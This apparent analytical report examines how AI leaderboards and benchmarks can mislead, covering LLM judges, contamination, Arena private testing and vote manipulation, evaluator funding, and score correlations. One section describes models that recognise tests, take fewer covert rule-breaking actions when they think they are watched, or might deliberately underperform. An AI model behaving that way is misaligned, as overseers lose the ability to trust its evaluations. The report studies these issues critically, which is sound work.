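A judge who disagrees with an Arena voter may be right, so the Arena figure isn't an error rate in the usual sense. MMLU questions, however, have correct answers. If 17 judges made independent mistakes, each would have to be wrong about 40% of the time for the majority to be wrong 23% of the time. More likely, the judges share many of their mistakes, which Ba and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data and similar preferences. If so, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

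These rates probably overstate the errors in the Intelligence Index, because choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking whether an answer matches a known one, which is all the judge does in HLE-Diamond.

A more direct measure comes from August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older judges with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had selected for strong agreement with human judgment. The same update corrected the grading of a customer-service test. Most models moved by less than a point on the index, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. The affected tests together made up 44% of the index, so that model rose by an average of about 6 points on them. The leaders stayed the same, but 2.7 points is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models.

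Program-based grading can also mark correct answers wrong. The index used to give code in its scientific programming test 60 seconds to run, so correct but slow programs counted as failures until the company raised the limit to 300 seconds.

A grader may also lack the evidence it needs. The judges for AA-Briefcase see the submitted files but not the source files cited in them, and they must not fail a citation just because they can't check it. Suppose a plan for the grooming van attributes an insurance quote to an email that never mentions one. The plan could pass a criterion that only requires a source, and would fail only if another criterion gave the correct figure.

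### Leaked questions and private test sets

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it would otherwise have to work out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, then repeated the estimate without the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the quality gaps between them changed enough to move Zhu's estimate of how fast AI prices fell at constant quality by 0.49 log points a year. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%.

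This is reassuring for ranking the models, but much less so for measuring how far apart they are. Even the ranking may be less reliable at the top, because a correlation over a wide range of models can stay very high when a few leading models change places.

The usual remedy is to keep the test private. Private tasks or answers accounted for about 20% of the Intelligence Index in version 4.1 and 40% in version 4.2. The share was 45% in version 4.3, according to an announcement reproduced by The Code, and 60% in version 5. The company withholds different things in different tests:

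- AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode, AutomationBench and Omniscience use private tasks.
- CritPt's solutions stay on a server that its authors run. Approved laboratories and researchers can submit answers for grading without seeing the solutions.
- GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and both Terminal-Bench tests are public. They make up the other 40% of the weight.

A private test set stops a model from learning the answers from a public web page, but the developer can still train on similar tasks. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there to test it. Only the developer's promises and the evaluator's contract then prevent the developer from reusing the questions.

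Models with tools can also find answers during the test. The solution to a FrontierCode task, for example, may already be online, so a program scans the record of each attempt and scores it zero if the model looked the solution up.

Private tests are harder for outsiders to check. FutureHouse could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions and answers were public, but outsiders can't audit all of AA-Briefcase in the same way. Some evaluators publish a sample as a compromise. If 5% of the answers in a private test were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain about five errors, which is enough to reveal a problem but not to correct the rest of the test.

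### Easy tasks and consistency

Hard tests show the most difficult things a model can do, but give little evidence of how reliably it does easy ones. For example, a booking assistant that reads 30 handwritten appointment cards a day with 97% accuracy will misread about one a day.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such tasks built at Google. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The test has 136 families of four closely related prompts, or 544 in all. Four people tried one prompt from each family, and the researchers kept the family only if at least three people answered correctly.

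Each model attempted every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This gives 100% for six correct answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's consistency score. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family, its ordinary accuracy is 96%, but its consistency score is only 33%.

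| Model | Accuracy on one attempt | Consistency across a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 86% for consistency. Claude Opus 5.5, which led version 5 of the Intelligence Index at launch, ranked twelfth of 18. Part of its low score comes from refusals rather than wrong answers. It refused only 1.6% of attempts, but its consistency would have been 67.4% without those refusals.

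Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy when a model has to succeed 16 times in a row, but the models scored higher than they would have if their mistakes were independent. An accuracy of 96.8% on each attempt would then give a consistency of 59%. Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Kelly and colleagues found that, across models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, so the consistency score measures missing abilities as well as erratic performance.

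Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistency by 42 points on mathematical and rule-based tasks but only 3 points on visual ones. A business that uses a model only for text should expect fewer failures than the overall score implies.

The test is also harder than a random set of easy tasks would be, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one existing model had failed. The final panel of models used for this filtering had three Gemini models, three Claude models and one from OpenAI. That may have favored prompts that Gemini and Claude models get wrong, and may partly explain why OpenAI's models did so well. Although the tasks are meant to be easy for people, individuals got 90.8% of the tested prompts right, which is less than the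 best models managed on a single attempt. Nobody measured how consistent one person would be across repeated tries.

Writing clear questions was difficult even at this level. Of the 251 families that were easy enough for people, a quality check removed 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and grading issues. The check seems to have worked. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the models' answers that had been marked wrong, it found that only about 3% might have been right.

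Evaluators can also measure consistency on harder tasks. Artificial Analysis' test of data analysis counts a task only if the model solves it on all five attempts. But that test is outside the main index. GDP.pdf, which is in the index, also has five attempts per task but reports their average.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, and evaluators often make this obvious. The instructions for AA-Briefcase describe the task as part of a "simulated workplace scenario", and HLE-Diamond requires every answer in a fixed format with a confidence score.

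Models can also work out that they are being tested from less obvious clues. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. Given one conversation of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

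Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. A 2025 study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, by Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that it does. Models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test, and took more when the researchers altered the reasoning to remove that awareness. The models in both studies are now old, and the second study concerns honesty rather than skill.

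If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an evaluation could rank it above a model that is better in real use. Suppose model A breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks it takes to be tests and 6% of the others. If it recognises 80% of test tasks and mistakes 10% of real ones for tests, it breaks the rule in 2.8% of test tasks but 5.6% of real ones. Model B breaks the rule in 4% of tasks of either kind. Even when both models are tested under identical conditions, B looks worse than A but is better in real use.

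If a model recognises that it is being tested, its scores for following rules, such as the guardrails in AutomationBench, are more likely to be distorted than its scores for knowledge. A model can't answer a physics question just by recognising that it is part of a test, although it might try harder or deliberately do badly. Evaluators can reduce the distortion by using tasks that closely resemble real requests, and can estimate its size by running the same task with and without signs of a test.

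### Uses without an answer key

The Intelligence Index consists mostly of English text, and its designers wrote or collected the tasks in advance. Many everyday requests don't fit this format because a good answer depends on the person asking, and often on what they say next. For example, someone may want a wedding speech, a name for a dog-grooming business, advice on a quarrel with a sister, or a partner for a role-playing game.

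Since September 2026, the index hasn't included a test in which a user replies to the model. Earlier versions included customer-service tests where another language model played the customer. Artificial Analysis replaced the last of these with AutomationBench, in which the model interacts only with software.

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in ten common benchmarks. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of labelled features, and measured how strongly the benchmark questions activated each feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Discussion of English football was among the best-covered topics. The least covered included the limits of role-play and references to the user's own messages. This is only indirect evidence about gaps in the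 index, which uses different, mostly newer tests, but conversation is missing from the index too.

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index "may not apply directly to every use case" and tests some of the missing abilities separately. Its multilingual index has about 400 questions in each of 16 languages, including Swahili, Bangla and Burmese. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model could do well on them and still write an awkward letter in Swahili. Other tests cover images, legal work and medical records.

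Some fixed test suites show that a rubric can grade open-ended answers when experts agree on what a good one must contain. Physicians can agree, for example, that a reply about chest pain should mention emergency care. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so HealthBench deducts 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000, or about 6 points for a reply of 3,000 characters. A rubric is less suited to a wedding speech, because the person who has to give it is a better judge than any panel of experts.

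## How developers can influence each score, and who pays the evaluators

A developer can raise a language model's score without helping its users much. On Arena, the most disputed way to do this is private testing, in which developers submit several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the ratings privately, and then choose which variant to release.

### Choosing the best of several variants

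Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each. Each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so some variants score too high and others too low by chance. The highest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the top-rated variant will look about 1.54 × 11 = 17 points better than it is.

| Equally good variants | Average error of the best one, in standard errors | Apparent gain with 1,000 votes each | Apparent gain with 3,000 votes each |
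|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Votes cast after the choice reduce this gain. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the winner's first 1,000, about 6 of the 17 points remain. If it counts only the new votes, the expected gain is zero.

In practice, variants also differ in real strength. Suppose the ten true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The variant with the highest score then leads the average by about 1.54 × √(20² + 11²) = 35 points. Real strength accounts for 20²/(20² + 11²), or 77%, of that lead, which is 27 points. The other 8 points are luck, and fresh votes remove only those.

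The other 27 points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, though other users may not benefit. The winning variant may reason better or just have a more appealing tone.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the main study of these practices, covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this.

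**Private variants.** Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 10 private variants to Google, none to academic labs, and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong developer.

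Singh and colleagues described this as an unstated policy that favoured a few developers. LMArena disputes both claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that the rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It adds that large labs test more models because they build more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

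LMArena's reply shows that private testing was not a secret, but it is less convincing evidence that everyone knew the rules. In it, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. Cohere's nine tests also include variants that the researchers submitted to study the practice. And even if all developers may test several variants, one with 27 still has an advantage over one with a single model.

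In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average, though a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena objected to the 100-point figure because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

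LMArena's estimate is about right if the variants' scores differ only by luck, since the table above gives 14 points for the same case. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the chance error in a rating with 1,000 votes, so the larger figure is plausible only if the variants really differ. LMArena accepts that private testing helps developers find their best models and approves of this. The remaining dispute is whether a developer that can run many tests should have this advantage over one that can't.

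The researchers also tested the effect on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the scores did not differ substantially because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the argument about selection, which depends on such chance differences. A developer that could publish only the higher score would rank four places above where the lower score would put it.

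Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The difference is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant. Cohere had considered both good enough to release.

On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the sampled battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to make the site more pleasant to use. Under LMArena's current reweighting, extra battles make a model's rating more precise but do not raise it. They also give the developer more data, because a developer that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

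Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the data went to developers of proprietary models, 29.7% to developers of open-weight models and 8.9% to developers of fully open-source models. LMArena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama, and said that open models made up 40.9% by its own count. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

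**Training on Arena data.** To test the effect of this data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
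|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Cohere's summary for general readers, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), describes the gains as win rates 20–30% higher. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed benchmark with an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Arena. This objection is fair, because the 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard scores and Arena's rankings may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source.

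The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts. Some gains may also come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. But training on conversations might not raise scores on a multiple-choice test even if it made the model a better assistant in general. A fourth copy of the model, trained on conversations from another website, would have been a better test.

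Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. These included 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models.

Removing models can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change over time. In a simulation with four models, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but 20% on another. When D was removed before the second kind became common, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so it ranked too high. The simulation shows how the distortion works but not how large it is on Arena, where few models differ this much between tasks. In its reply, LMArena didn't dispute the count and promised to mark retired models.

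### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena, ranking second. Users were puzzled because the model they could download seemed worse than several that ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had submitted a slightly different version to Arena, "optimized for conversationality". This experimental version lost ground when LMArena corrected for tone and emojis.

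LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which entered the leaderboard in about 32nd place, more than 100 points below the first model. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the first model was customised to please voters. It also published over 2,000 of that model's battles and updated its rules.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would add only about 22 points by luck, so most of the fall in rating must come from a real difference between the two models. More votes on the experimental version would not have exposed the problem, because its high rating was accurate for that version, which the public couldn't download.

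Complaints about other models rest on weaker evidence. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest but did worse in his own use, while Claude 3.5 did better than he expected from its rank. But his work may differ from what most Arena visitors ask for.

### Arena's present rules

Arena has adopted some of the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

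| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | Not adopted. Only the developer sees the results, and it can withdraw the model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit. Developers can test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty the most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments, and reweighted ratings |
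| List every removed model | Adopted |

If a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to do this only for developers testing more than ten variants in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. Arena now applies the rule regardless of the number of variants but doesn't say how many votes are enough. The rule corrects for most of the luck in private testing, provided readers notice the label and the early votes don't keep too much weight.

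Arena also has a rule aimed at cases like Maverick. A developer can have a score listed at launch, before general release, if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model generally available within two weeks and keep it accessible for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

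Only the early-release route requires this written promise. For other models, the main safeguard is fresh votes after release, which work only if Arena tests the same version that customers get. As late as April 2026, Arena let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) for a public model's test. A developer could have used this option to give voters a friendlier version than customers got by default. The newer rules no longer mention it.

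Arena reserves 20% of battles for public models, which guarantees them some votes, but private models can take part in any of the rest. Arena also continues to share conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. The rules therefore do little about the unequal access to data that Singh and colleagues criticised, and a developer that tests 20 variants still learns more about Arena's visitors than one that tests two.

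### Vote manipulation

People can also influence ratings by voting for a model regardless of its answers. Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent this. But according to research that Singh and colleagues cite, attackers can often work out which model wrote an answer and then vote for it or against its rivals at low cost.

The effect of rigged votes depends on how many genuine votes a model has. For a model with 1,000 votes against equally rated opponents, about 30 extra wins would raise the rating by 10 points. With 20,000 votes, it would take about 600. New models' ratings are therefore the easiest to change, because they have the fewest votes.

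Arena filters out anomalous voters and identity leaks, blocks automated visitors with Google's reCAPTCHA, and limits votes from each network address. These defences make an attack slower and more expensive, but they can't identify a dishonest vote with certainty. Most visitors cast only a few votes, so a filter has little evidence about any one person.

Developers have the most to gain from manipulation, and Singh and colleagues point out that Arena tells them when a test begins and their model's code name. It isn't possible to tell from the public votes whether anyone has taken advantage of this, because Arena removes suspicious votes and private battles before releasing data.

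### Influence on structured tests

A developer can also select lucky results on a benchmark. Suppose it runs ten equally good versions of a model on a public test with 100 tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each task. The standard error of each score is 5 percentage points, so the best version will score about 58% on average. A private test on Arena requires visitors to vote, but a developer can run a public benchmark itself, without anyone outside the company knowing about the other nine runs. A new run of the selected version by an outside evaluator removes the upward bias from picking the best score, as fresh votes do on Arena.

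Developers can influence a score by choosing the test settings. OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran the test himself with a different harness, o1 solved about 30% (Reiter, 2025). Reiter concludes that OpenAI had gamed the benchmark, though he allows that its changes might be justified.

The evidence better supports his narrower point that such scores can't be compared with those of other systems. Cuadron's harness may have been a poor fit for o1, so 30% isn't necessarily the true score either. Third-party evaluators reduce this problem by using one harness for every model.

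**Training aimed at a benchmark.** In 2025, researchers at Microsoft gave models only the text of bug reports and asked which file needed fixing. The models named the right file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in at most 53% of problems from projects outside the benchmark. The gap suggests that the models partly remembered the projects or the solutions. It doesn't show that any developer trained on them deliberately, because the projects are popular and their code appears all over the web.

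OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the reference solutions, and that many of the remaining problems had faulty tests.

Deliberate preparation for a test is hard to prove because it can look like ordinary training. A developer that wants a better programming assistant will train it on thousands of software problems, and some will resemble those in the test. The score is misleading only if it rises more than the model's performance on similar work outside the test.

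FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a test. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Under their contract, Epoch AI could not reveal this until about the time OpenAI announced, in December 2024, that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

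OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-back set of 50. It had agreed verbally not to train on them. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the December one. Outsiders had no way to check the first score at the time, though none of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

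A held-back set helps only if it is large enough. Suppose a model solves about a quarter of the problems. With 250 problems that the developer has seen in full and 50 that it hasn't, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points. The model would have to score about 13 points higher on the problems the developer has seen for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Smaller advantages would usually go unnoticed.

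Evaluators often need a model before release to publish a score on launch day. In July 2025, for example, xAI gave Artificial Analysis early access to Grok 4, which then took first place on the Intelligence Index. Without early access, readers would have only the developer's own figures at launch. But the developer decides which version evaluators get and who can test it, so an evaluator may worry about losing access after an unfavourable report. Evaluators can retest the public version after release in case it differs from the one they were given, but the developer still controls who gets early access.

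### Who pays the evaluators

When LMArena became a company in April 2025, it said it hadn't fully worked out its business model but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. In September, it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, for model developers and other businesses. Customers get detailed analyses of how users respond to a model, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

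The company raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its value in May 2025, according to LMArena (2026). Its annualised revenue was then $30 million, and by June it had passed $100 million, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. Customers pay for what they use, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the chief executive acknowledged this income isn't recurring. In October, the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

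Some of the money comes from the companies that Arena ranks. TechCrunch asked whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. Two of Arena's investors also have ties to these companies. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners as joint leaders of the October round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

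LMArena promises to evaluate every model by the same method, regardless of commercial interests, and offers flexible prices to non-profits and developers of open-weight models. Its published ranking software and data make it hard to simply add points to a customer's score, but it has more discretion over which votes to filter out, how often models appear and how many private tests it has room for. Large customers can also buy more feedback, even if the method is the same for everyone, so the paid service could widen the gap in data that Singh and colleagues described.

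In its October announcement, quoted by IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that fixed benchmarks fail once models detect they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party. The first claim is too strong for tests of knowledge, and it is also an argument for the product Arena sells. At the same time, Arena launched a ranking of how well models stick to what users asked for and report honestly on their work. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. This ranking will need particularly close outside scrutiny because Arena is judging the honesty of its own customers' products.

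Structured evaluators have similar conflicts of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes both Arena and Scale AI as private evaluators because each keeps at least part of its evaluation hidden. Scale AI sells training data to developers whose models it ranks, and in June 2025 Meta, which has its own models on the market, bought 49% of the company.

Artificial Analysis earns money mainly from businesses that subscribe to its reports and AI companies that pay for private, custom tests, its founders said in a January 2026 interview. They said that nobody can pay for a place on the public leaderboard. They also said the company runs some tests through accounts that don't carry its name, so that a developer can't easily give it a better version of a model than ordinary customers get. Its early investors include Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta's AI division in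 2025.

Epoch AI publishes a list of its funders. Its largest funder has been the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, including the FrontierMath commission. After the criticism in January 2025, it disclosed what OpenAI owned and could see, so readers can take this into account when they compare OpenAI's FrontierMath scores with other developers'.

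## How closely votes and benchmark scores agree

Reported rank correlations between user votes and benchmark scores range from −0.30 to 0.97. Much of that variation comes from the choice of models and benchmarks.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

Two measures can correlate strongly even if they disagree about every close contest. Take nine models, three from each of three generations. Both measures rank every newer generation above the older ones, but within each generation they put the three models in opposite orders. The rank differences in each generation are 2, 0 and 2, so the squares add up to 24 and

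rho = 1 − 6 × 24 / (9 × 80) = 0.8.

Someone choosing among the three newest models would get opposite advice from the two measures, despite the correlation of 0.8.

The effect depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a score on either measure is the sum of a model's general ability and something specific to that measure, such as a pleasant tone for votes or a fixed answer format for a benchmark. If general ability has a standard deviation of s across the models, and the specific part has a standard deviation of u on each measure, the expected correlation is

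s² / (s² + u²).

When u is 10 rating points, the correlation is 0.99 for a set of models where s is 100 and 0.20 for close rivals where s is 5, even though the two measures are equally good in both cases.

Comparisons between benchmarks show the same pattern. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that these correlations depend heavily on the range of models compared. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. In a shorter version of the analysis, Epoch AI names METR's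 measure and FrontierMath as cases where correlations are high even though current models differ.

The median correlation between benchmarks from different fields is 0.68, so a correlation of about 0.7 between votes and benchmarks doesn't show that votes are an unusually poor measure. These medians are rough, though, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

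### Two earlier comparisons

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compared 160 benchmarks with the judgments of 2,104 paid annotators. The annotators made more than 13,000 comparisons, rating each model's answers against those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human scores, and the researchers concluded that cheap automated tests can predict human preferences surprisingly well.

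However, the study covered only four models, the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They differ mainly in size, so the larger ones should do better on most tests and also please more people. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so about seven of 160 benchmarks would match the human ranking exactly by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all the correlations. This was unavoidable, because the scores of four models can vary around their average in at most three independent ways.

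Human scores for safety, and for resisting attempts to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, were exceptions and tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into such answers, or that the safety comparisons weren't very good. Human scores for help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, were another exception and had little relation to most benchmarks.

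In a later study with more models, *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks. Thirteen of these models also had Arena ratings, and for those 13 the average task score correlated with the Arena rating at about 0.86.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups tasks on which the same models do well, to reduce the 44 tasks to eight skills. The average of the eight skills correlated with Arena ratings at 0.73. When they used a related method, principal component analysis, the correlation was 0.28. The same scores for the same 13 models therefore gave correlations ranging from 0.28 to 0.86, depending on how the researchers combined them.

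With 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Maimon and colleagues report that the figure barely changed when they left out one model at a time, which shows that no single model produced the result. Any two of those samples share at least 11 models, though, so the check can't show that new models would give a similar figure.

Scores on a single task, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, had a correlation of 0.97 with the votes. This was the highest of 44 correlations, so it would probably be lower for a new set of models.

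Among the eight skills, general language understanding and specialist knowledge correlated strongly with the votes, while exactness with facts and figures and graduate-level reasoning correlated only weakly. Maimon and colleagues infer that voters favour fluency, brevity and apparent confidence over abilities that take careful checking. The correlations can't establish this, because graduate-level reasoning would also correlate weakly if few Arena prompts called for it. A preference for brevity is also hard to reconcile with the advantage longer answers have on Arena.

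The most useful example is a pair of models with Arena ratings of 1322 and 1316. With a gap of 6 points, the higher-rated model is expected to win 51% of votes, but the two had clearly different skill profiles. Strengths and weaknesses can cancel out in a rating. The owner of the grooming van might care about only one of the eight skills, such as getting the fuel costs exactly right.

### Ten models with the same starting point

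*RSI Arena*, the October 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, is the best-controlled comparison so far, because the models it compared were the same age and size. Ten AI agents, each powered by a different leading model, trained the same base model, which had about 30 billion parameters and could continue a text but had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for calls to AI models. The agents chose their own training data and methods. They knew that the results would be judged by people and scored on hidden tests, but not which tests.

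The researchers ran 20 benchmarks on the finished models, 16 for capability and four for safety. They used NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base model, as a reference:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base model's score).

A model's overall progress is its median progress on the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct beat the base model by more than 10 points. The median excludes the other four because the formula would divide by a small or negative number.

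People compared the models in a blind arena for four days, online and at a conference on language models in San Francisco. They wrote their own questions or drew them from a bank. The researchers excluded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, and votes on answers that used web search. The ratings used the remaining 795 votes.

| Agent that trained the model | Benchmark progress | Rating without style control | Median answer, in tokens |
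|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1161 | 519 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 1064 | 523 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 1043 | 454 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 992 | 335 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 983 | 342 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 967 | 358 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 962 | 394 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 936 | 326 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 913 | 269 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 796 | 61 |

Benchmark progress and ratings correlated at 0.73, or 0.72 with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. Individual benchmarks varied much more.

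| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, graded by a language model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, graded by a language model | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| BBEH | Varied reasoning problems | 0.75 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

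With only ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. The overall correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.9, so the study shows that votes and benchmarks agreed to some extent, but not how closely.

The ten models had the same starting point, but their ratings without style control spanned 365 points, so the highest-rated model would be expected to win 89% of votes against the lowest-rated one. Agreement between votes and benchmark scores across such a wide range is weak evidence that they agree at the top of a public leaderboard, where a few points separate the leaders.

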